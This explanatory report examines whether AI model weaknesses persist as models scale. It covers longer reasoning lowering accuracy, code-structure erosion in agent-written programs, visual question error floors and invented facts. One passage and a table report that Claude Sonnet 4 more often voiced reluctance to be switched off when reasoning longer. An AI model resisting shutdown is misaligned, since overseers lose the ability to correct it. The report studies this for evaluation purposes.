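When Gema and colleagues gave the models more test-time compute, scores on the prize tasks mostly stayed flat or rose. So they built new tasks to find out whether longer reasoning could also lower scores, and tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The simplest task is a counting question with irrelevant material in the middle. In an example from Gema and colleagues' summary, you have an apple and an orange, a friend says there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a Navel, and the question is how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Other versions insert snippets of Python code. The researchers also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits, and to solve logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some arrangements.

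The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, they used the prompt to give the model a token budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096, and told it to use the full amount. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. They then compared average accuracy across budgets. In the natural set-up, they mentioned no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length of reasoning. They then compared average accuracy at each rank, from shortest to longest.

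| Test | Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, maths distractors | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% | About 85–90% | Both |
| Counting, five maths distractors | DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 30% | Natural |
| Counting, code distractors | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% | About 80% | Controlled |
| Willing to be switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% | Controlled |
| Willing to be switched off | o3 | 72% | 76% | Controlled |

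Gema and colleagues identify five ways models went wrong. In one, Claude models increasingly worked irrelevant details into their calculations. In their written reasoning, they often reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

OpenAI's models mostly resisted distracting details but were misled by questions that resembled well-known problems. One question describes a room in which there is a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and began applying its mathematics. o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, probably because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

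In the grading task, some models moved from sensible assumptions to poor ones. Hours of study had by far the strongest correlation with students' real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Showing the models several students with their actual grades removed the problem for every model except o3-mini. In the logic puzzles, models lost focus, tried one arrangement after another and doubted deductions they had already made.

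The fifth finding is that Claude Sonnet 4 more often expressed reluctance about being switched off when it reasoned more, though it also questioned whether this preference was real. It was the only model with a consistent decline on that test, and most of the other safety tests showed no clear trend, so this is weak evidence of a general effect.

Longer reasoning hurt performance mainly on tasks that the researchers had designed to produce this effect. Accuracy held up on standard arithmetic problems, even those with simple irrelevant facts added. Distractors from unrelated fields, such as philosophy, lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

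### Whether the length causes the errors

A model that makes a mistake early in its reasoning may write at length because it is stuck, and then answer wrongly. The early mistake would then cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer, and stopping the model sooner would not have helped. *Re²* (2026) gives some support for this. Among 128 answers collected for each problem, the longer ones were less accurate, and the cases examined usually contained a critical mistake near the beginning. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that longer natural reasoning went with more incoherent errors, meaning errors that vary from one attempt to the next, as we would expect if models were getting confused.

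Gema and colleagues' natural set-up can't rule this out. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, which *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) identifies as a source of false correlations. But it doesn't remove differences in confusion, because a model can be confused on one attempt at a question and not on the next.

The controlled set-up addresses the objection because the researchers chose the budget before the model began, so confusion during an attempt could not affect which group the attempt belonged to. Drug trials follow the same logic when they compare everyone assigned the drug with everyone assigned a placebo, whether or not they took their pills. If accuracy is lower at larger budgets, then asking for more reasoning caused the decline. The strict instruction to use every token may have caused it, rather than the extra length, but the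 Claude models showed the same decline on the task with maths distractors when the prompt told them they need not use the whole budget.

Claude models did worse on maths problems with distractors when they reasoned longer in both set-ups, so longer reasoning probably does harm there. On the logic puzzles, all nine models were less accurate in their longer answers in the natural set-up, but in the controlled set-up four improved with larger budgets and the other five showed no clear trend. Confusion therefore explains the puzzle results better than harm from longer reasoning does. It may also explain DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, which did not appear when the researchers set the budget.

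Two papers from 2026 found the same pattern but did not settle its cause. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting material to eleven existing datasets and found that accuracy declined as reasoning grew longer. This correlation alone does not show that the length caused the errors. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. On those questions, accuracy peaked when reasoning was about as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter, and fell on either side of that range.

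Extra test-time compute has had mixed effects on more recent models. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested them on words such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, which gives each type of case equal weight, rose from 0.156 with no reasoning to 0.942 at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell slightly between its two highest settings and Gemini 3 Pro's between low and high, but each model's scores varied by less than 0.03 overall. Test-time compute can also be used to collect several answers and combine them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that using five answers per question raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 12% and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 3.7%. These studies used different tasks from Gema and colleagues', so they don't show whether the newest models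 would still miscount the fruit.

### A trend that one instruction reversed

Length can also explain some inverse scaling by model size. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) compared 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with 70 billion or more, and the average gap was 28.4 percentage points. Nobody had designed these problems to trip up large models, so the 7.7% is a better guide than the prize to how often inverse scaling occurs in ordinary tests. It is close to the result for BIG-Bench, an older collection in which 12 of 204 tasks showed inverse scaling.

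Hakim suspected that large models made mistakes because they wrote too much, so he gave seven models the 115 problems again with a strict word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics. Accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5% in the large models and fell by 3.1 points in the small ones, which cut the small models' lead from 44.2 points to 14.8. On two benchmarks, the large models moved ahead. They went from 13.1 points behind to 7.7 ahead on the school mathematics problems, and from 27.3 behind to 15.9 ahead on science questions. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the gap grew slightly.

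The size of the effect is uncertain. Hakim calls the 67% reduction in the gap an upper bound, because he chose the large models partly for their tendency to overexplain. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, also fall below his threshold for that label. He selected problems on which the small models had done better, so some of their original lead was probably luck, which tends to disappear when the prompt changes. But if luck were the whole explanation, the small models should have lost much more than 3.1 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the large models had an ability that the standard prompt concealed, at least in mathematics and science.

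### Extrapolating a downward trend

By Wei and colleagues' count, the downward trends on seven of the eleven prize tasks did not continue in the next larger model, PaLM, which already existed while the contest was running in 2022. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, the most striking case, fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% in GPT-4.

We also cannot assume that every decline will reverse soon, as GPT-4's score on Memo Trap and the recent results on stray instructions show. Trends can reverse more than once. When McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's largest model at successive points in its training, accuracy on Resisting Correction fell, recovered, and then rose and fell again.

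Knowing the likely cause of a decline has not made it much easier to predict whether performance will recover in larger models. McKenzie and colleagues expected recovery to be more likely where the cause was misleading examples or an easier task inside the real one. PaLM's performance did recover or improve on both tasks with misleading examples. But it kept getting worse on two of the four tasks with an easier one inside, the same proportion as among the tasks with a strong prior.

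A downward trend would be poor protection even if it were certain to continue. If larger models are worse at a harmful task, a user can choose a smaller one, which is also cheaper and easier to obtain. If longer reasoning makes a model worse, the user can ask for less of it. Claude Opus 4, for example, counted the fruit almost perfectly when it barely reasoned. A weakness prevents harm only if every model and setting available to the user fails at the task, so a score that is low and flat across all of them is more useful to a safety argument than one that starts high and falls.

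## Whether the structure of AI-written code has improved

Poor code structure may be a weakness that persists as models scale. Models have become much better at writing programs that work, and in 2026 several groups measured whether those programs are also well organised. Their results differ, partly because they tested different developers' models and partly because "well organised" can mean several things.

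### What structure means in a program

Programmers divide a program into functions, which are named blocks of instructions that each do one job. In an online shop's software, one function might calculate the tax on an order. If every page that shows a price uses that function, a new tax rate means changing one line. If the programmer instead copied the calculation into 14 places, someone has to find and change all 14, and a missed copy will charge some customers the wrong amount. Both versions work equally well when the shop opens, so placing a test order would not reveal the difference.

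Global structure is how a program divides its work among functions and files, and how much those parts depend on each other. A reader can judge a single function on its own, but faults in global structure mostly appear later, when somebody needs a feature the original author didn't plan for. Most coding benchmarks give an agent one task in a program that people have already organised and check whether the result passes a set of tests, so they end before most of these faults would appear.

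### Programs that agents have to keep extending

Orlanski and colleagues built SlopCodeBench to cover the later stage. It has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code, so it has to work out how the program works from the code alone.

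In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to handle Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific code through the first version will face large rewrites at the second and fifth checkpoints, while one that kept that code separate can add languages without changing the rest.

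The specifications describe what the program must do and leave its internal organisation to the agent. They include some examples, but the agent cannot see the tests. A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make the agent fail every checkpoint in a problem. A more lenient score, the core solve rate, requires passing only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or illustrates. Neither score isolates structure, because a well-organised program can still fail a hidden test of an unusual case. Orlanski and colleagues therefore measure structure separately, as erosion and verbosity.

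### How erosion and verbosity work

Structural erosion starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the function chooses between alternatives. Each function has a "mass" that combines its complexity with its length:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

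erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and two more with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25. Only the large function is above the cutoff, so erosion is 200 ÷ 250 = 0.8. If a programmer splits it into four functions of complexity 6, nothing is above the cutoff and erosion falls to 0. The program still makes much the same decisions, and how easy it is to change now depends on whether each of the four pieces does a sensible job, which the formula doesn't measure.

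The cutoff of 10 strongly affects erosion in a small program like this one. If the programmer splits the large function into two halves of 50 lines, erosion is 0 when each half has a complexity of 10 and about 0.76 when each has 11. Averaging over many programs smooths out such jumps, but an agent could still score well by keeping its functions short, even if it divided the work among them badly.

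Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that fits both descriptions counts once, so if 30 lines of a 100-line program match a pattern and 10 are duplicates, including 4 that also match a pattern, its verbosity is 0.36.

Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicts the pass rate and the agent's costs at the next. The correlations were −0.02 and 0.17, and they changed little when the researchers varied the cutoff and the weight of function length. The number of lines in the program was a better predictor, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Erosion therefore describes a real pattern in the code, but there is little evidence that it measures how hard the code is to extend.

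### Successive releases from two developers

For example, in a problem called forge, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The final version handles seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches. Opus 4.7 never moved the repeated code into its own function.

The next table compares successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The figures up to Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 come from Orlanski and colleagues, and the later ones from Snorkel AI's leaderboard as it stood in November 2026. Lower erosion and verbosity are better.

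| Release | Effort setting | Checkpoints solved (%) | Core solve rate (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2 | 57.7 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Opus 4.6 | High | 9.7 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8 | 71.9 | 0.495 | 0.24 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | High | 9.7 | 56.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
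| GPT 5.3 Codex | High | 11.2 | 60.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | High | 10.7 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT 5.5 | High | 14.8 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3 | 70.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Medium | 15.3 | 67.9 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT 6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3 | 68.4 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Medium | 14.8 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

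Erosion varies between programs by about 0.2 around each average. If the 36 problems are treated as independent, each average has an uncertainty of roughly 0.03. The rise from 0.70 to 0.76 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 is therefore hard to distinguish from no change, but the fall from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5 is much too large to be chance.

OpenAI's improvement did not last beyond GPT 5.5. GPT 5.6 Sol had an erosion of 0.66, although it ran at a higher effort setting than GPT 5.5. GPT 6 Sol at medium effort had the highest erosion of all 34 runs on the leaderboard. GPT 6 Astra did better than GPT 6 Sol but worse than GPT 5.5. From the four releases up to GPT 5.5 alone, we would probably have predicted that code from OpenAI's models would soon match human code on this measure.

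Whether Anthropic's models have improved depends on the effort setting. At medium effort, Opus 5.5 has the same erosion as Opus 4.5, while at extra-high effort its erosion is well below that of any earlier Opus model. The older models ran at high effort, which lies between the two. If Opus 5.5 would score around 0.6 at high effort, between its other two scores, Anthropic's models have improved since Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1, another recent Anthropic model, scored 0.47 at extra-high effort, which supports this.

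Verbosity fell at both companies, from 0.48 in Opus 4.7 to 0.35 or less in Opus 5.5, and from 0.50 in GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.23 or less in GPT 6 Astra. Newer models write less repetitive code, even when they still concentrate decision logic in a few large functions.

GPT 6 Astra solved a record 16.3% of checkpoints. That is 32 checkpoints to GPT 5.5's 29, a gap that chance could easily produce. Core solve rates have risen more clearly, by 16 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Models have become better at the main behaviour a specification describes, but they still rarely get everything right when extending a program.

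Each release was also tested in the harness version of its time, and a harness can change the results by itself. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding harness with the same model and found that quality shifted, sometimes for the worse, after particular changes to the harness. Prompts can differ too. The leaderboard has three unlabeled GPT 5.4 runs, with erosions of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51, which match three different prompts in Orlanski and colleagues' paper. The leaderboard doesn't list the prompt for the newer models either, so part of their change could come from new instructions.

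### Human programs and better instructions

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. These human projects averaged 0.34 on erosion and 0.19 on verbosity, against 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. A project's popularity made little difference. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects for which they could measure the trend, compared with 77% of the agents' runs, and the human code decayed more slowly.

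However, the people and the agents did different work. Many of the human projects are large and old, and their maintainers knew they would have to keep working on the code. The agents' standard prompt was to satisfy the specification, and it included the sentence "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues did not ask human programmers to write the 36 programs under that instruction, so some of the gap may come from the assignment rather than the agents' ability.

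Their prompting study suggests that much of it does. They gave three models an "anti-slop" prompt that told them to group related functions, avoid huge ones and cut several kinds of clutter.

| Model | Erosion, standard prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Checkpoints solved, standard (%) | Checkpoints solved, anti-slop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7 | 9.2 |
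| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8 | 9.2 |

With an anti-slop prompt that added a few lines of instruction, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 fell below the human average for erosion. The prompt lists faults close to those that the formula measures, so it may have improved the score more than the design. GPT 5.5 also solved fewer checkpoints with it, 18 instead of 29. A second prompt, which instructed the agent to plan before writing, reduced erosion less and lowered the number of solved checkpoints slightly more on average. Both prompts mainly improved the programs' initial quality, which still declined as the agents extended them. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose programs were better at the end than at the start.

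A user can also ask an agent to tidy the code afterwards. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly refactor existing programs, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. Most of the improvement came in the first pass, and every model reached the top maintainability grade of SonarQube, a common code-checking tool. The agents kept editing in later passes, which added code and made its parts more dependent on each other for little benefit. SonarQube measures properties such as complexity and duplication, so a top grade has some of the same limits as a low erosion score.

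A more direct test is to try building on the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of certain functions from real programs and had an agent write new ones. They kept only versions that passed the original tests. Then they gave the agent a further task on either its own version or the human one, so that only the authorship of the earlier code differed.

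Across four models and four benchmarks, the agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons. GLM 4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, had the largest drop, resolving 45.2% of one benchmark's tasks on human code and 32.0% on its own. Some of the other differences amount to too few tasks to interpret. For example, GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on one benchmark is a difference of two tasks out of 16.

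Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain which tasks went wrong. Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors were better predictors. A model could therefore have a low erosion score and still leave code that the next agent struggles with. The experiment has only one round of building on earlier code, and its models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several later releases have replaced.

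### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Human reviewers can notice whether a change fits the surrounding program, which formulas mostly can't measure. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes, or PRs) for three projects without knowing who or what had written them. The main analysis covers changes by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, that had already passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified.

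Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR used this as the human baseline and divided each model's approval rate by it, so a model with 34% of its changes approved scores 50%. On this scale, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the tests.

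This is good evidence that tests overstate how usable the code is. METR's evidence about the trend is much weaker. Approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is compatible with no difference. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than test scores.

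METR says it is not claiming a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompts and elicitation would probably fix many of the remaining problems. The changes were also small, with human solutions altering about 17 lines on average, so a maintainer's decision is little evidence of whether a model could organise a large program.

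In the study, GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, and quality mostly improved from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On SlopCodeBench, OpenAI's next few releases had lower erosion than Anthropic's, so the ranking of the two companies is not stable. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five agents' pull requests in real projects and found that Claude Code's had the most levels of nesting and the most branches per line. But those differences were small, and Claude Code's pull requests were also much larger than the others'.

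### A claim that rests on five data points

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post, draws the stronger conclusion from METR's approval rates that models have not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the five rates: a gently rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a constant. It tests each description by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the description to the other four, and predicting the missing rate. The constant predicted best, with an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the line.

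The square roots of these scores give typical errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points. The best and worst descriptions differ by less than 1.5 points in a comparison of five models.

The method also favours a constant over a line when there are so few data points, because a line fitted to four noisy results can slope the wrong way, while their average is more stable. If maintainers approve about a quarter of a model's solutions to the 95 tasks, chance alone produces an error of about 6.5 points in each rate on METR's adjusted scale. With five evenly spaced releases, we should expect the line to beat the constant only if the true rate rises by more than about 11 points over the whole period, so a real improvement of eight or ten points would usually look flat.

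The result for the constant is also doubtful because it implies no improvement at any time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet onwards. METR describes the increase from that model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet as large, and the post itself suggests there may have been a step up at about that time. A test that misses this increase is weak evidence about whether smaller ones followed.

Models can improve even when their approval rate stays flat. The rate barely moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many solutions that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The post has no evidence about models after Claude Sonnet 4.5. In mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a list of the group's shorter research updates, contained no repeat of the experiment with newer models, so approval rates are missing for the year in which agents changed most.

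### Evidence that quality has risen

Anthropic reports that many of its employees think Claude's code was worse than the company's human-written code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. The company expected Claude's code to become better than its engineers' within the year. Its employees had plenty of Claude's code to judge, since by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software.

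The judgement is informal, however, and Anthropic sells the model. Anthropic's engineers also direct Claude, review its code and work in programs that already have a structure. Parity under those conditions is compatible with high erosion when an agent starts from nothing and nobody reviews its code for eight steps. Parity is still some evidence that models can sometimes produce well-organised code.

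Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* measures performance on similar work. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, and agents have to add features or investigate bugs from short messages like those colleagues send each other. The basic solve rate counts all solutions that work, while the "tasteful" solve rate counts only those that also pass four checks: a rubric for the task, a limit on bloat, consistency with the project's conventions, and quality relative to an expert's solution. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judge the quality of the code and its fit with the project.

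All the models below ran in the same harness. The last column shows the share of working solutions that also met the design standard, calculated as the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

| Release | Basic solve rate (%) | Tasteful solve rate (%) | Working solutions that met the design standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 46.8 | 18.1 | 39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 44.2 | 30.5 | 69 |
| Opus 5 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 56 |
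| Opus 5.5 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1 | 16.8 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 34.7 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 | 36.8 | 61 |

The tasteful rate has more than doubled at both companies. But design itself improved mainly with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, when the share in the last column rose from about 40% to between 56% and 69%. The share has since moved up and down by amounts that could be chance, given roughly 50 working solutions per model. Most of the later gain in the tasteful rate came from solving more tasks rather than from better design.

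These scores depend heavily on the method. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a tasteful rate of 15.9% for GPT-5.5 in early July 2026, and *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported 29.5% for the same model at the end of the month. Between the two reports, the benchmark's developers introduced a panel of two judges, ran each model three times and changed which tasks counted. Opus 4.8 rose only from 25.0% to 30.5%. The table uses the newer method throughout, but scores this sensitive to method are weak evidence for small trends.

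In the later July results, three models tied at 34.7%, each solving 33 of the 95 tasks that counted. They had only 13 solved tasks in common, and together they solved 55. Someone who could try several models and recognise the best answer would therefore do much better than any one score suggests.

### Keeping to a design and choosing one

In most of these tests, the agent either inherits a structure or can choose its own. Companies often have fixed rules, such as which database to use and how to divide the program into layers. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) gave agents 80 web services to build from scratch and 20 features to add. They kept the required behaviour the same while increasing the number of structural rules. For the more capable set-ups, the share of checks passed was on average 30 percentage points lower under the full set of rules than under the loosest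 specification. For some weaker set-ups, it fell almost to zero. The most common errors were in the code that reads and writes stored data.

Most of these agents could write a working service or follow a few rules, but doing both at once was much harder. They did better with small, explicit web frameworks than with ones that rely on many conventions. The results come from a single point in time, May 2026, so they don't show whether the 30-point drop is shrinking.

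Choosing a design is a different skill, which Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026) studied in *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* They used a university assignment to program Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. In object-oriented design, programmers group data and functions into classes that usually correspond to things in the problem. Zhang and colleagues identified six such things in Kalah's rules: the board, the game, the player, the pit, and two special kinds of pit called houses and stores.

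Researchers compared programs by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 93 student projects from 2021, before AI coding assistants were common, and 57 from 2024. All the programs passed the assignment's 19 tests. Even when the prompt gave specific design advice, the typical AI program had classes for only two or three of the six things in the assignment, compared with five in the typical 2021 project and four in the typical 2024 project. None of GPT-5.4's 90 programs had a class for houses or stores. The largest class held 41% to 52% of the code in the typical AI program and 31% in the typical 2021 project.

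The AI programs were also shorter than the students', and those by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer "code smells", recognised signs of poor design. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as oversimplification. That is a matter of judgement for such a small game, because a competent programmer might store the seeds in a simple list without a class for a pit. The simpler design would cause problems only when somebody changed the game's rules, and the assignment ended before that. Still, putting most of a program's logic in a few classes is the same fault that erosion measures in functions.

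The two Google models provide rare evidence from a third developer. With the most specific prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every test at the first attempt in 4 of 90 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 83. Yet the newer model represented fewer of the six things, put more of its code in one class and had about four times as many code smells per line. Specific design advice helped it a great deal, raising its typical program from one class to four. Correctness improved greatly between the two models while most measures of design got worse, but one pair of models, one of them a preview version, cannot establish a trend.

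### What has stayed flat, and for whom

The best evidence that a weakness has stayed flat across model releases is erosion in programs that an agent builds alone, from scratch, with no instruction about quality. Anthropic's models showed no improvement from Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Opus 4.7, and even Opus 5.5 is clearly better only with more effort. OpenAI's models improved, then lost much of the gain after GPT 5.5, so their trend is unstable rather than flat. The share of checkpoints that the best model solves completely has also barely changed since GPT 5.5, but that score reflects missed edge cases as well as structure.

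Other aspects have improved. Verbosity has fallen in both companies' models, to around or below the human average in GPT 6 Astra. The design of small changes to programs that people have already organised improved sharply with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both released by mid-2026, and has levelled off since. METR's data do not show whether maintainers accept more of the code than they did in September 2025.

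Even the result that shows the least improvement measures how models write code by default, which may reflect training that rewards working code more than good structure. GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half when the prompt asked for cleaner code, and Opus 5.5's fell by almost a third at a higher effort setting. A safety design that relies on poor structure to prevent a harm would have to work even when a user asks for cleaner code and raises the effort setting.

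## Other weaknesses that lasted, and some that did not

Researchers have tracked several other weaknesses across successive releases, but comparing only two releases can mislead. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3% of its academic references and GPT-5-mini only 11.4%, which suggests that the weakness is disappearing. But Claude Haiku 4.5, released at about the same time as GPT-5-mini, was at the opposite end of the ranking from it. Telling a lasting weakness from a temporary one requires results from at least three generations tested in much the same way, and few weaknesses have been tested that thoroughly.

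### Visual questions that no model size solved

Vision-language models answer questions about images. They convert an image into visual tokens, which the language model inside them processes along with the question. A developer can scale such a model by using a larger language model or more visual tokens per image.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) varied both. The researchers tested 26 models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, including three successive generations of InternVL, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered four sets of multiple-choice questions about detailed images, resized to between 224 and 4,096 pixels on the longer side. For QwenVL, the number of visual tokens ranged from about 37 to about 15,000. InternVL's count changed much less, because it depends mostly on the image's shape. The full grid had 650 combinations of model,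 image size and question set.

They then fitted a formula to the share of wrong answers:

error = *e* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *R*ᵝ

*N* is the size of the language model, *R* is the number of visual tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. As *N* and *R* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and leave *e*, the error floor. A floor of 0.2 would mean that models got at least a fifth of the questions wrong, however large they were and however many visual tokens they used.

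The average floor was 0.073 for perception tasks and 0.155 for reasoning tasks. Both medians were 0.001, the lowest value the fit allowed, so a minority of tasks raised the averages. Ten of the 40 fits had a floor of 0.2 or more. The highest floor, 0.78, was for reasoning about whole scenes in aerial and satellite images, while most text-reading tasks had almost none.

Individual questions looked much worse. Zhao and colleagues followed each question through all the sizes in a model series, which gave 19,890 records. In 30.7% of them, average accuracy was below 20%. The paper summarises this as about a third of questions staying wrong at every setting, which is a little too strong, since a question could be right in almost a fifth of the settings and still count. But of the low-accuracy records that the researchers could follow to the largest settings, 85% were still below 20% there. Only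 8% to 10% of records met a stricter definition, which also required that the probability of the right answer hardly change with scale.

A task's fitted floor can be near zero even if models never improve on many of its questions. One reason is that an average hides small groups. If models never improve on two questions in a hundred, the error can still fall to 2% and look as if it is vanishing. The other reason is that the floor is an extrapolation, and very different floors can fit the same measurements. The error rates below, in percent, come from two invented curves.

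| Relative model size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with no floor | 50.0 | 39.7 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Curve with a 10% floor | 50.0 | 39.4 | 31.6 | 11.8 |

The curves never differ by more than 0.3 points over a hundredfold range of sizes, so no realistic test could tell them apart, even though on one curve a tenth of the questions never improve. The real fits had a similar problem. On one set of perception questions, InternVL2.5 had a floor near zero, but error fell so slowly that halving the size-dependent part of it would take a model about 27,000 times as large. For InternVL3 on another set, refitting the formula to resampled images gave floors from 0.001 to 0.52. The records of individual questions are therefore better evidence of a lasting weakness than the floors.

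Even those records come from models that had to reply with a single letter and so had no chance to reason in writing. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a score below 20% often means that models kept choosing the same wrong option. They may have misread the image in the same way each time, but an error in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

### Invented facts

A model invents a fact when it doesn't know the right one and answers anyway. Its knowledge and its tendency to guess can change separately.

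*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models' factual knowledge with 1,400 questions that ranged from famous facts to very obscure ones, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size. But newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual knowledge had followed the trend for reasoning and similar skills, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

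So recall of rare facts is flat along one axis and improves along another. This is probably because a model can't work out a fact such as an institution's founding year and has to store it in its parameters. *KGHaluBench* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters failed to recognise the subject of a question 54.75% of the time, compared with 11.91% for large proprietary models. The large models' rate of mistakes about details was only about a quarter lower.

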